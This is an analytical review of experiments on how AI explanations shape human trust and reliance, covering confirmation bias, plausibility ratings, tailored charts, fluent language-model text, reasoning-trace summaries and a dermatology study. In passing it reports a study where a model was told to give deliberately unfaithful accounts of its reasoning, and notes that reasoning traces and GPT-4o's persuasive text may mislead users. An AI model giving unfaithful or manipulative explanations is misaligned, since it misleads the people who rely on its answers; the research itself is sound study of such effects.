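Bayes' rule suggests that people may be biased if agreement raises their confidence more than disagreement lowers it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could adjust a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them. Participants also took account of how strongly a partner agreed, but not of how strongly a partner disagreed. Doubts about the partner don't easily explain this difference, because a firm objection should usually count for more than a hesitant one.

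Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' own experiment, run in 2026, is harder to interpret. The 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, and for each one they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave two or three sentences of reasons. The researchers had written a recommendation for every option in advance, so the voice could confirm the participant's choice in half the cases and contradict it in the other half. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed them. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

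The researchers treat the gap between those percentages as confirmation bias, but a perfectly rational person would show a gap too, because someone who hears that her diagnosis is right has no reason to change it. If anything, a switch rate of 45.7% suggests that people were quite willing to listen to a contradiction. The confidence ratings look more like bias, since they rose after a confirmation and barely moved after a contradiction. But people were rating their final diagnosis, and almost half of those who heard a contradiction had switched. To show that people ignored the contradiction, one would have to check whether those who kept their diagnosis became less sure of it.

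Bias could also show up in how people respond to the order of events. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether a system's mistakes come early or late, but a person who interprets later evidence in light of a first impression can reach a different opinion depending on the order. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues found that people who first saw a system's correct decisions relied on it too much, while those who first saw its errors underestimated it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested order effects in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked a face found by a classifier, and they confirmed the box or moved it. In the first experiment, the box was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some participants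 and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had a small effect on how much participants followed the boxes and no effect on how accurate they thought the classifier was. But they had only six seconds for each picture and mostly had to look for a face, which left little room for interpretation.

A more direct way to test for lenient checking would be to plant the same flaw in two explanations, one supporting the participant's answer and one opposing it, and compare how often people find it. None of these experiments did that. Another approach is to show people how accurate the system is. If they still think less of it when its reasons look wrong to them, uncertainty about its accuracy can't explain why.

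### Explanations that made no sense to people

An experiment with pictures of cats and dogs comes close to that second test. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations*, showed 60 students 40 photographs, each with a label supposedly given by a classifier. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could see every mistake. The labels were right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half.

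A third of the students saw only the labels. Another third also saw red boxes around the animal's eyes, ears, snout or paws, as if the classifier had relied on those features. For the rest, the boxes marked meaningless areas such as trees in the background or a patch of fur. There was no real classifier, so the researchers drew the boxes by hand and checked with 14 other people that the two sets seemed sensible and senseless as intended. The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly and estimated its overall accuracy as a percentage.

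Students who had seen the senseless boxes expected more mistakes on the new photographs than either of the other groups did. Their percentage estimates were also lower than those of the students who had seen no boxes. Both differences appeared at both levels of accuracy, although the labels had been equally reliable for all three groups. Sensible boxes did not raise students' opinion of the system, perhaps because the students had assumed from the start that a system for recognising cats would base its labels on the cat.

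Nourani and colleagues conclude that people judge a system's accuracy less well when its reasoning makes no sense to them. The students who saw senseless boxes did underestimate the system compared with its record. But they had to predict how it would do on new pictures, and a classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them might well do worse on those, just as the husky classifier would fail on a husky in the snow. Predicting a lower accuracy was therefore partly reasonable. The experiment can't show whether the students' predictions were too low, because the classifier was invented and has no real accuracy on new pictures.

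The effect may not be general either. In Pafla and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people found explanations computed from a real language model less helpful than ones made by people, but their trust in the AI did not differ significantly. With about fifteen people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

### What ratings by people reward

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them. If readers prefer explanations that match their own reasoning, these ratings measure plausibility, and a faithful account of a model that reasons unlike a human will score badly. Nourani and colleagues make this point about the senseless boxes in their own study. A classifier may have used a patch of grass even if that patch means nothing to a person.

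Suppose a developer compares two methods of explaining the classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow. One method highlights the snow and the other highlights the animal's ears. Volunteers will probably prefer the ears, because that is how they would tell the animals apart. If the developer goes by their ratings, she will choose the method that hides the classifier's defect. She could instead test faithfulness by removing the snow from the pictures and seeing whether the predictions change.

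Pafla and colleagues directly compared explanations from people and from a machine. Participants read a passage of 125 to 175 words, a question about it and an answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. The explanations were saliency maps, a type of feature-based explanation that highlights the words that mattered most for an answer. To obtain human maps, the researchers first had 40 people answer questions and either highlight the words that justified the answer or explain it in writing. They computed the machine maps from the language model BERT with two standard techniques and showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had highlighted. By the researchers' measure, human and machine maps overlapped by only 16% to 24%.

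Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four of them wrong. The researchers split them into groups, gave each group a different kind of explanation or none, and told all of them that everything came from an AI. Participants rated the human maps 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than maps from integrated gradients, one of the two machine techniques. But people judged 72% of the answers correctly with the human maps, compared with 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no map. These differences were not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that either the human or the machine maps improved people's judgments. The human maps also contained no information about how BERT works.

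Participants who trusted the AI more tended to make worse decisions ($r = -0.38$), as did those who found the explanations more helpful ($r = -0.26$). The study's design partly explains this. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, far more than most people would expect, so it helped to be suspicious. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the participants who trusted it most might have done best.

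Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare a map with the words they would have highlighted themselves, and they call this explanation confirmation bias. They noticed it in themselves while preparing the study, when they were pleased with machine maps that marked the words they had in mind and frustrated by the others. Participants rated the quality of human maps above that of integrated gradients only when the answer was correct, which fits the idea that they shared an expectation of which words should be highlighted. However, maps that only marked the AI's answer in the passage did about as well as the human ones. Participants may have liked both because they could find the relevant sentence quickly, whether or not the map agreed with their reasoning.

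Plausibility also matters because explanations are supposed to help people reject bad predictions, which people can do only if some explanations seem wrong to them. Participants rated the explanations of correct answers higher than those of wrong ones, although some may have spotted the wrong answer first and marked down the explanation because of it. If a developer improves a method until every explanation sounds convincing, people can no longer use plausibility to spot bad predictions. Plausibility is useful when it differs between right and wrong predictions, and an average rating can't measure that difference.

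### Reasons that sound like one's own

People may also come to see an AI's reasons as their own after reading them. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 American online workers in August 2024 whether short news items leaned left, right or neither. Each participant judged three items on the same story, for 372 judgments in all. Following the two-step procedure, participants first answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the label that OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen, with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, before answering and rating their confidence again.

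There is no agreed truth about political slant, so the researchers compared all answers with the label that AllSides, a website that rates news outlets, gives each publisher. The AI matched this label in 49% of the judgments. Participants matched it 173 times both before and after they saw the AI's view, because 19 answers changed to the label and 19 changed away from it. Their confidence still rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and by almost the same amount whether the AI matched the label (0.46) or not (0.45).

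When asked why they agreed or disagreed with the AI, participants often said that it had reasoned as they had. The researchers counted 119 such comments, including one that its points were "exactly how I assessed it". Only 32 comments expressed disagreement with the AI. However, participants wrote these comments after reading the AI's reasons, and may have mistaken those reasons for what they already thought. Testing this would require collecting people's reasons before showing them the AI's.

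The rise in confidence could also have causes other than confirmation bias. Participants' first answers agreed with the AI in 61% of cases, and agreement is a reason to feel surer if one thinks the AI is any good. Participants also looked at each item a second time, which may have been enough to raise their confidence. But they became surer without becoming more accurate, by the only standard available. An official who became surer in this way while using her classifier would be less likely to ask for a second opinion on the students she had misjudged.

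People were also open to reasons against their first answer, at least when the AI gave enough of them. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, they switched in 15% of cases with the short explanation (10 of 68) and 42% with the long one (32 of 76). The AI produced the two versions separately and labeled 8 of the 60 items differently, but the overall difference in switching remained when the researchers left those items out. The experiment had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show how many people would have switched without an explanation.

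### Explanations tailored to the reader's beliefs

If people reject reasons that seem foreign to them, a designer could adapt the explanation to the person. Nourani and colleagues suggest customising its level of detail or style, because what readers find meaningful depends on their background and knowledge. A designer could go further and select the content by asking the official which features she considers relevant and showing her only those.

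There is a good case for this. A classifier may use thirty features, and nobody will read thirty bars for each of several hundred students. Every short explanation leaves something out, as LIME does when it keeps only the top $K$ words. An explanation in terms the official already uses is quicker to check, and it can still surprise her. If she considers grades decisive and her chart shows that they contributed nothing to a prediction, she has reason to look more closely.

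The objection is that a selection based on the official's beliefs also removes reasons she has not thought of. Suppose the average chance of dropping out is 30%, and the classifier gives 70% for the student whose grades from a semester at a partner university abroad arrived late. The missing grades add 30 points, unpaid fees add 12 and the student's age adds 6, while a scholarship takes off 8. The official has said that she cares about fees and scholarships, so the tailored chart shows her only those two bars. Both are accurate, but the chart leaves out the missing grades, which are the main reason for the prediction and the only one she could have recognised as a mistake.

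Tailoring of this kind filters out conflicting evidence, as confirmation bias would, before the reader sees the explanation. Two officials with opposite ideas about why students drop out could each receive a chart that seems to support her ideas, even for the same prediction about the same student. If people also update their beliefs selectively, as Bauer and colleagues report, months of such charts would make both officials more confident and widen their disagreement. Ratings would not reveal the problem, since both officials would probably find their charts very convincing.

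Adapting the wording carries less risk than adapting the content. A designer can replace "application mode 17" with a phrase that the official understands, and still choose which bars to show by the size of their scores. If she selects features by the reader's interests instead, she can add a bar for the remaining features as a simple safeguard, because SHAP scores add up to the prediction. The two bars on the tailored chart account for a rise of only 4 points, from 30% to 34%. A third bar, labelled "everything else", would show the remaining 36 points, and an official who checked what it included would find the missing grades.

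## Explanations that win acceptance for wrong predictions

Explanations can also persuade people to give up right answers. Suppose the official expects a student to graduate because his grades are good and he has told her about his plans for next year. The classifier predicts that he will drop out, and its chart shows unpaid fees and a late application. Both facts are true and sound like signs of trouble, so she changes her answer. The student graduates, so she would have been right if she had not seen the chart, even though it was faithful to the classifier and she read it carefully.

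Average accuracy can conceal this kind of harm. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system is right with probability $s$. An explanation makes people accept its predictions $a$ percentage points more often when they are right and $b$ points more often when they are wrong. The accuracy of their final decisions then changes by

$$\Delta = s\,a - (1-s)\,b$$

If the explanation is equally persuasive for right and wrong predictions, $a = b$ and the change in accuracy is $(2s-1)\,a$. With a system that is right 87% of the time, ten points of extra acceptance raise accuracy by 7.4 points, even though people have become no better at recognising mistakes. With a system that is right half the time, the same increase in acceptance doesn't change accuracy on average. Researchers therefore have to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong predictions.

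### Reviews and law school questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations had used AI systems much more accurate than their users. In one study, people looking for deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Participants would have done best by copying all of the AI's answers, so anything that made them copy more would have looked helpful.

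Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People judging reviews earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI, and they found out after each answer whether it was right.

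One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and confidence from the start. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the interface highlighted the words that LIME identified as most supportive of the AI's answer. A second version also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no automatic method that gave reasonable explanations, so they wrote a short argument for each option. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants therefore read an argument for it that the researchers had written to sound as good as the argument for the right one.

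On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance on any of them.

On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. With $s = 0.84$, these changes cancel out only if $b$ is 5.25 times $a$. Taken at face value, then, the highlighting on beer reviews lowered people's accuracy on wrong predictions by at least five times as many percentage points as it raised their accuracy on right ones, but the average barely moved because wrong predictions were rare.

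People who saw explanations did about 5% better on book reviews when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. After seeing a few clear mistakes, they may have learned to rely on it less, however convincing the highlighting was. People in the book review task were also the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

The comparison group also saw the AI's answer and confidence, so neither can account for the differences. But the comparison doesn't show why the highlighting persuaded people. An earlier pilot study with 150 workers suggests that some readers may have missed part of the evidence. Some beer reviews began with praise and ended with a complaint, and if the interface highlighted only the praise, a reader could stop there and miss the complaint. She need not be impressed by the AI for this to happen, because the explanation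 directed her to only half of the evidence. Highlighting words for both answers reduced overreliance in the pilot study, but it did not improve overall accuracy there or in the main experiment.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which highlighted both sides only for the 25 reviews on which the AI was least confident. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25, so people who rejected its answer every time would have been wrong more often than right. They needed to recognise the seven mistakes, and the AI's lower confidence could not help them do that because it applied to all 25 reviews.

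People who build models can be misled too. Bansal and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that explanations can lead data scientists to trust a model too much when they consider whether to deploy it. Kaur and colleagues relied on ratings of trust, whereas Bansal and colleagues measured decisions. A data scientist who misreads a chart can do more damage than the official, who may be wrong about one student. If the data scientist approves a faulty model, everyone who later uses it has to deal with its mistakes.

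### Explanations as a sign of competence

Explanations might persuade people simply by being there. The official may glance at a chart, take in none of it, and assume that if the system can explain its prediction, the prediction must be well founded. If so, an empty or invented explanation should be about as persuasive as a real one.

Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with justifications that contain no information, which they called placebic explanations. According to Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, these affected trust about as much as real explanations did. That result concerns trust rather than reliance.

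Spillner and colleagues also tested decisions in a 2023 online experiment. They gave 80 people ten songs from the Eurovision Song Contest of 1980 to 1998 and asked whether each had come first or last. Participants saw the lyrics and heard a 20-second clip of each song. After answering all ten, they saw predictions presented as those of an AI trained on artists, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers. The AI did not exist, and a program chose the predictions so that half were right and about half contradicted the participant.

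Half of the participants saw only the predictions. The other half also saw explanations that the researchers called bogus, meaning plausible but unrelated to how the prediction was made. The researchers made these by picking a line of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. One text predicted that the Austrian song "Einfach Weg" would win, partly because a line about having thought it was too late suggested perseverance. It also mentioned the singer's "emotive delivery", which an AI given only the lyrics and the names of the artist and country could not have known about.

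People switched at the same average rate, 8%, with or without the invented explanations. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned a right answer in 9% of disagreements without explanations and 7% with them. Yet those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median score of -0.22 compared with -0.55 on a scale from -2 to 2. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so the difference may be due to chance. Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and none pointed out that the explanations included information the AI could not have had.

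This is weak evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people. Hardly anyone changed their mind with or without an explanation, so there was little switching for an explanation to affect. The group with explanations also happened to do better before seeing the AI's predictions (70% right compared with 63%), so it had more reason to keep its answers. In the same research group's student drop-out experiment, text explanations appeared to make people switch more, but those texts contained the classifier's real feature scores, so that experiment can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content.

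The prediction-only group in the Eurovision experiment rules out the possibility that people switched because of the predictions alone. A third group with faithful explanations would have shown whether people can tell real reasons from invented ones. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this. Participants imagined a news reporter writing a headline and reported how much they trusted a language model's suggestions. Some explanations came from a model that the researchers had told to lie about its reasoning. When participants ranked responses, they trusted those with deliberately unfaithful explanations less. But when they saw one of these responses by itself, they trusted it as much as one with a genuine explanation, according to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The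 official is normally in this second situation, with one chart for each student and nothing to compare it with.

The "genuine" explanations in that study were also a model's descriptions of its own reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge they may have been inaccurate. The results therefore show how people react to a model told to lie compared with one told to be honest, not how they react to explanations whose faithfulness is known.

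### Text that is easy to believe

Explanations may also persuade people because they are fluent, meaning easy to read and take in. People may mistake this ease for a sign that they understand the subject or that the conclusion is true. If fluency matters, a well-written explanation should persuade more than a clumsy one that gives the same reasons, whereas the writing should make no difference if the mere presence of an explanation is enough.

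Fluency is a bigger issue with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, because they give polished reasons with almost every answer. Developers often tune these models on people's ratings of their responses. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that psychologists have found people prefer explanations that are longer, more detailed or seem more informative. Ratings can therefore reward text for sounding informative, just as they can reward a picture that highlights a husky's ears instead of the snow.

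Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw responses of every kind. The explanations gave details supporting the answer but did not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

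Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People who saw an explanation were also more confident in their own final answer, rated the justification more highly and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Mistakes could therefore go unnoticed for longer, since asking a follow-up question is one of the few ways to discover them.

The same people answered with and without explanations, so the results can't be due to one group being more trusting than another. They could still be due to the mere presence of an explanation, its fluency or the facts in it. Presence alone can't explain them, because people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. A relevant fact is a good reason to accept an answer, and someone who can't check a claim may reasonably give it some weight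 even if it is false.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study, people overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. A default explanation often sounds just as confident when the model is close to guessing as when it is almost certain. The official could at least see a probability of 51% or 95% next to a classifier's prediction, but someone reading several confident paragraphs may not be able to tell the difference.

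### Neutral and persuasive stories

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of explanations to test whether more persuasive wording increases reliance. They recruited 320 people through Prolific. Half predicted whether secondary school students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. Each participant made 20 decisions in a one-step procedure, with a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o on screen, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

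A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-4o in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete, which made it harder to skip than the explanations in the drop-out experiment. The three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, so these factors are unlikely to explain any difference between the styles.

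People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations was not significant, and extremely persuasive ones seemed to have even less effect. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more as the language became more persuasive. People who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared.

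This result fits the idea that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, but it doesn't rule out an effect of fluency. GPT-4o's neutral text was already fluent, and its extremely persuasive text contained exaggeration and manipulative language that may have put people off. A better test of fluency would give people the same reasons in either polished or clumsy language. A third group could read a text of the same length with no reasons in it, to measure the effect of presence.

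Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanations may still have affected it. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if an explanation made people accept both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only two points. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a small change.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the explanations made people worse at recognising the AI's mistakes. Participants who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions by at least as much as they did for right ones, so the gap tended to shrink. About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw its prediction alone, compared with 31% who read neutral explanations and 23% to 24% who read persuasive ones.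 The drop with persuasive explanations was not statistically significant either, but it would be worth testing in a larger study, because people who beat the AI must have been right more often than wrong when they disagreed with it.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some language models write out many intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of the trace. The trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but that record may be inaccurate. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied how such text affects users by extending the earlier experiment in which people overestimated how well they had done with a language model's help.

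In one experiment, 559 people worked on ten LSAT problems, five of which the AI answered correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer, and a second also saw a summary of its reasoning. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5, so a difference between models can't explain the results. The summary group trusted the AI more (3.83 compared with 3.61 on a five-point scale) and found it more pleasant to use. But the two groups solved almost the same number of problems, 6.11 with summaries and 6.18 without. Both groups thought they had solved about eight.

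Equal scores do not show that the summaries were harmless. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so if the summaries made people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, the average score would stay about the same. The summaries may also have raised trust without changing decisions, as bogus explanations seemed to do in the Eurovision experiment. Telling these two possibilities apart would require separate figures for right and wrong answers.

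A third group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the AI's answer. This group solved only 5.46 problems and overestimated its performance the most. The long text may not be the cause, because this group also used a different model. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so the group used gpt-oss-20b. The two models' final answers were equally good on these problems, but their traces may have differed in quality. Hiding the answer behind a button could also have affected performance.

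Fernandes and colleagues favour fluency as an explanation for why people overrate their own performance. In their analysis, enjoyment of the interaction mediated the link between seeing a trace and overestimating one's score, but trust in the AI did not. However, they asked about enjoyment after the task, so believing they had done well might have led people to remember the task as more enjoyable.

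### Exam problems that most people could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested how an explanation affects people who can't check the answer themselves. They showed 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged whether eight AI answers, four of them correct, were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

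One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The table shows how each group judged the answers.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
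| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The figures only partly support this. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. A full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the 3.8-point rise could easily be chance.

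The researchers also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it, but it was highest in the group without explanations (47.3%) and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the others. They attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is probably true, but it also implies that the explanations gave the other groups some help. Participants shown arguments for and against had the lowest false trust and accepted wrong answers least often, though with groups this small the advantage needs confirmation.

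The researchers chose problems that were too hard for most participants, so people were unlikely to judge an answer by solving the problem and ignoring the explanation. But this also meant that few participants had a right answer that an explanation could lead them to abandon. People who said they knew the solution gave theirs before seeing the AI's. They judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only its answer, 76.9% with an argument for it, 63.6% with a full trace and 61.5% with arguments for and against. These percentages must be based on few judgments, but they suggest that an explanation can confuse people who already have an answer, even if it helps those who don't.

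Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, but only 56.5% of the full traces. A different model had written the arguments afterwards, knowing only the problem and the answer, so they could not show how the first model had reached it. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). They may have taken a helpful trace as a sign that the answer was right. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have rated traces more favorably when they had already accepted the conclusion.

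### Two opposite effects on car buyers

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied how an explanation might both protect people against wrong predictions and lead them to accept such predictions. In March 2025, they asked 200 people on Prolific whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgment, saw a classifier's prediction and could then change their answer. They received no feedback. For 102 participants, the prediction came with SHAP scores, while the other 98 saw only the prediction.

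The classifier was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the data about the cars so that half of the predictions participants saw were wrong. On average, each person gave up a right answer for a wrong prediction about once (0.995 times) across the twelve cars, but corrected a wrong answer only 0.6 times. Participants would therefore have done slightly better if they had kept their first answers whenever the classifier disagreed.

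The SHAP scores made little difference. The published correlations imply that people who saw them made about 0.29 more wrong switches and 0.08 more right ones over the twelve cars. With 200 people, either difference could be due to chance. The Eurovision experiment, which also recorded people's answers before they saw the AI's, found no increase in wrong switches either. Bansal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found clearer increases in acceptance of wrong answers, but their participants saw the AI's answer from the start. Their experiments therefore show that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers, but not how often those people would have answered correctly on their own. People may also be less willing to change an answer they have already given, although inexperienced participants in the drop-out experiment often gave up right answers after reading a text explanation.

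Matschak and colleagues looked for opposite effects that could add up to the small overall difference. After the task, they asked participants how clearly they understood the classifier's reasoning, how competent they thought it was, and how responsible they considered it for the outcome. People who saw SHAP scores found the reasoning somewhat clearer. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how these attitudes related to the number of wrong switches.

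| Path from perceived clarity to wrong switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | -0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the classifier's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the classifier more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people with the same trust and sense of responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer wrong switches. But people who found it clearer also tended to consider the classifier more competent and more responsible, and both attitudes went with more wrong switches. Overall, greater perceived clarity went with more wrong switches. Its total effect on right switches was almost the same (+0.174), so people who thought they understood the classifier followed it more often whether or not it was right.

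The researchers randomly assigned which participants saw SHAP scores, so the groups are unlikely to have differed much to begin with, and the control group rules out the prediction as the source of any difference that explanations made. But the researchers did not assign attitudes, so this design does not show that clarity, trust or responsibility caused anyone to switch. Participants answered the questions about these attitudes after all twelve cars, and someone who had followed the classifier several times might have called it competent and responsible to justify having done so.

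Explanations may also lead people to accept wrong predictions by making them feel less responsible for the decision, which is a different problem from being swayed by an explanation's presence or fluency. An official who sees a full set of reasons next to a prediction may feel that someone has already done the thinking, and that a mistake would be the system's fault. She could then accept a wrong prediction even though she found the chart unconvincing and knew enough about the student to reject it.

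## Clinicians and other experts

The official in the earlier examples often has little more to go on than a student's record, but a doctor has trained for years to tell one rash from another. This knowledge might protect her against a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction. It might also just make her less willing to change her mind, so that she rejects good advice as readily as bad. She resists the AI when it is wrong in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by how she responds when it is right.

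### Moles and rashes

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians between March and September 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four diseases, such as atopic dermatitis or Lyme disease. Here the AI was right about 79% of the time.

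Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a few lines of text. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the text. The researchers gave it the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis from the photograph, so the text did not necessarily describe how the classifier had reached its diagnosis.

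The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants had the AI's help. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the diagnosis they put first.

| What participants saw | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Laypeople, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
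| Similar photographs | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by another 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. Text still improved their accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. With the same effects, it would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Neither the gain nor the loss was statistically significant by itself, but text significantly widened the gap between people's accuracy with right predictions and with wrong ones.

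One of the misleading texts was about an unusual but harmless mole that the classifier had labeled a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. This is a real warning sign for melanoma, so the text sounds convincing to someone who has just learned the signs.

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. When it was right, accuracy rose about 10 points less for those who read text explanations than for those who saw only the prediction, although the 95% interval runs from 22 points less to 2 points more. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference between text and no text was not significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*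 (2026) points out.

Text did improve how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy ($r = 0.49$, compared with $r = 0.08$ without any AI). A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are unreliable can refer those patients to a specialist, so this may be useful even if her first diagnosis is no more accurate.

### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. But without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, compared with 69.7% for laypeople on their easier task, so the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen by 21 percentage points.

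The physicians could also have adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses without any effect on their scores. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, a physician thinks it is pityriasis rosea, and the AI says atopic dermatitis. If she switches to the AI's diagnosis, her accuracy stays at zero because her own was also wrong. She could also list the AI's suggestion second, after her own diagnosis. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure overreliance on this task, which would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

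There are clearer signs that the physicians were hard to persuade. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right in about 80% of cases. So when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first at most about two times in five. They were more willing to list it somewhere, since the share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to 59.6%. Many seem to have treated the AI's answer as one possibility to consider, which is a normal way to use a list of diagnoses.

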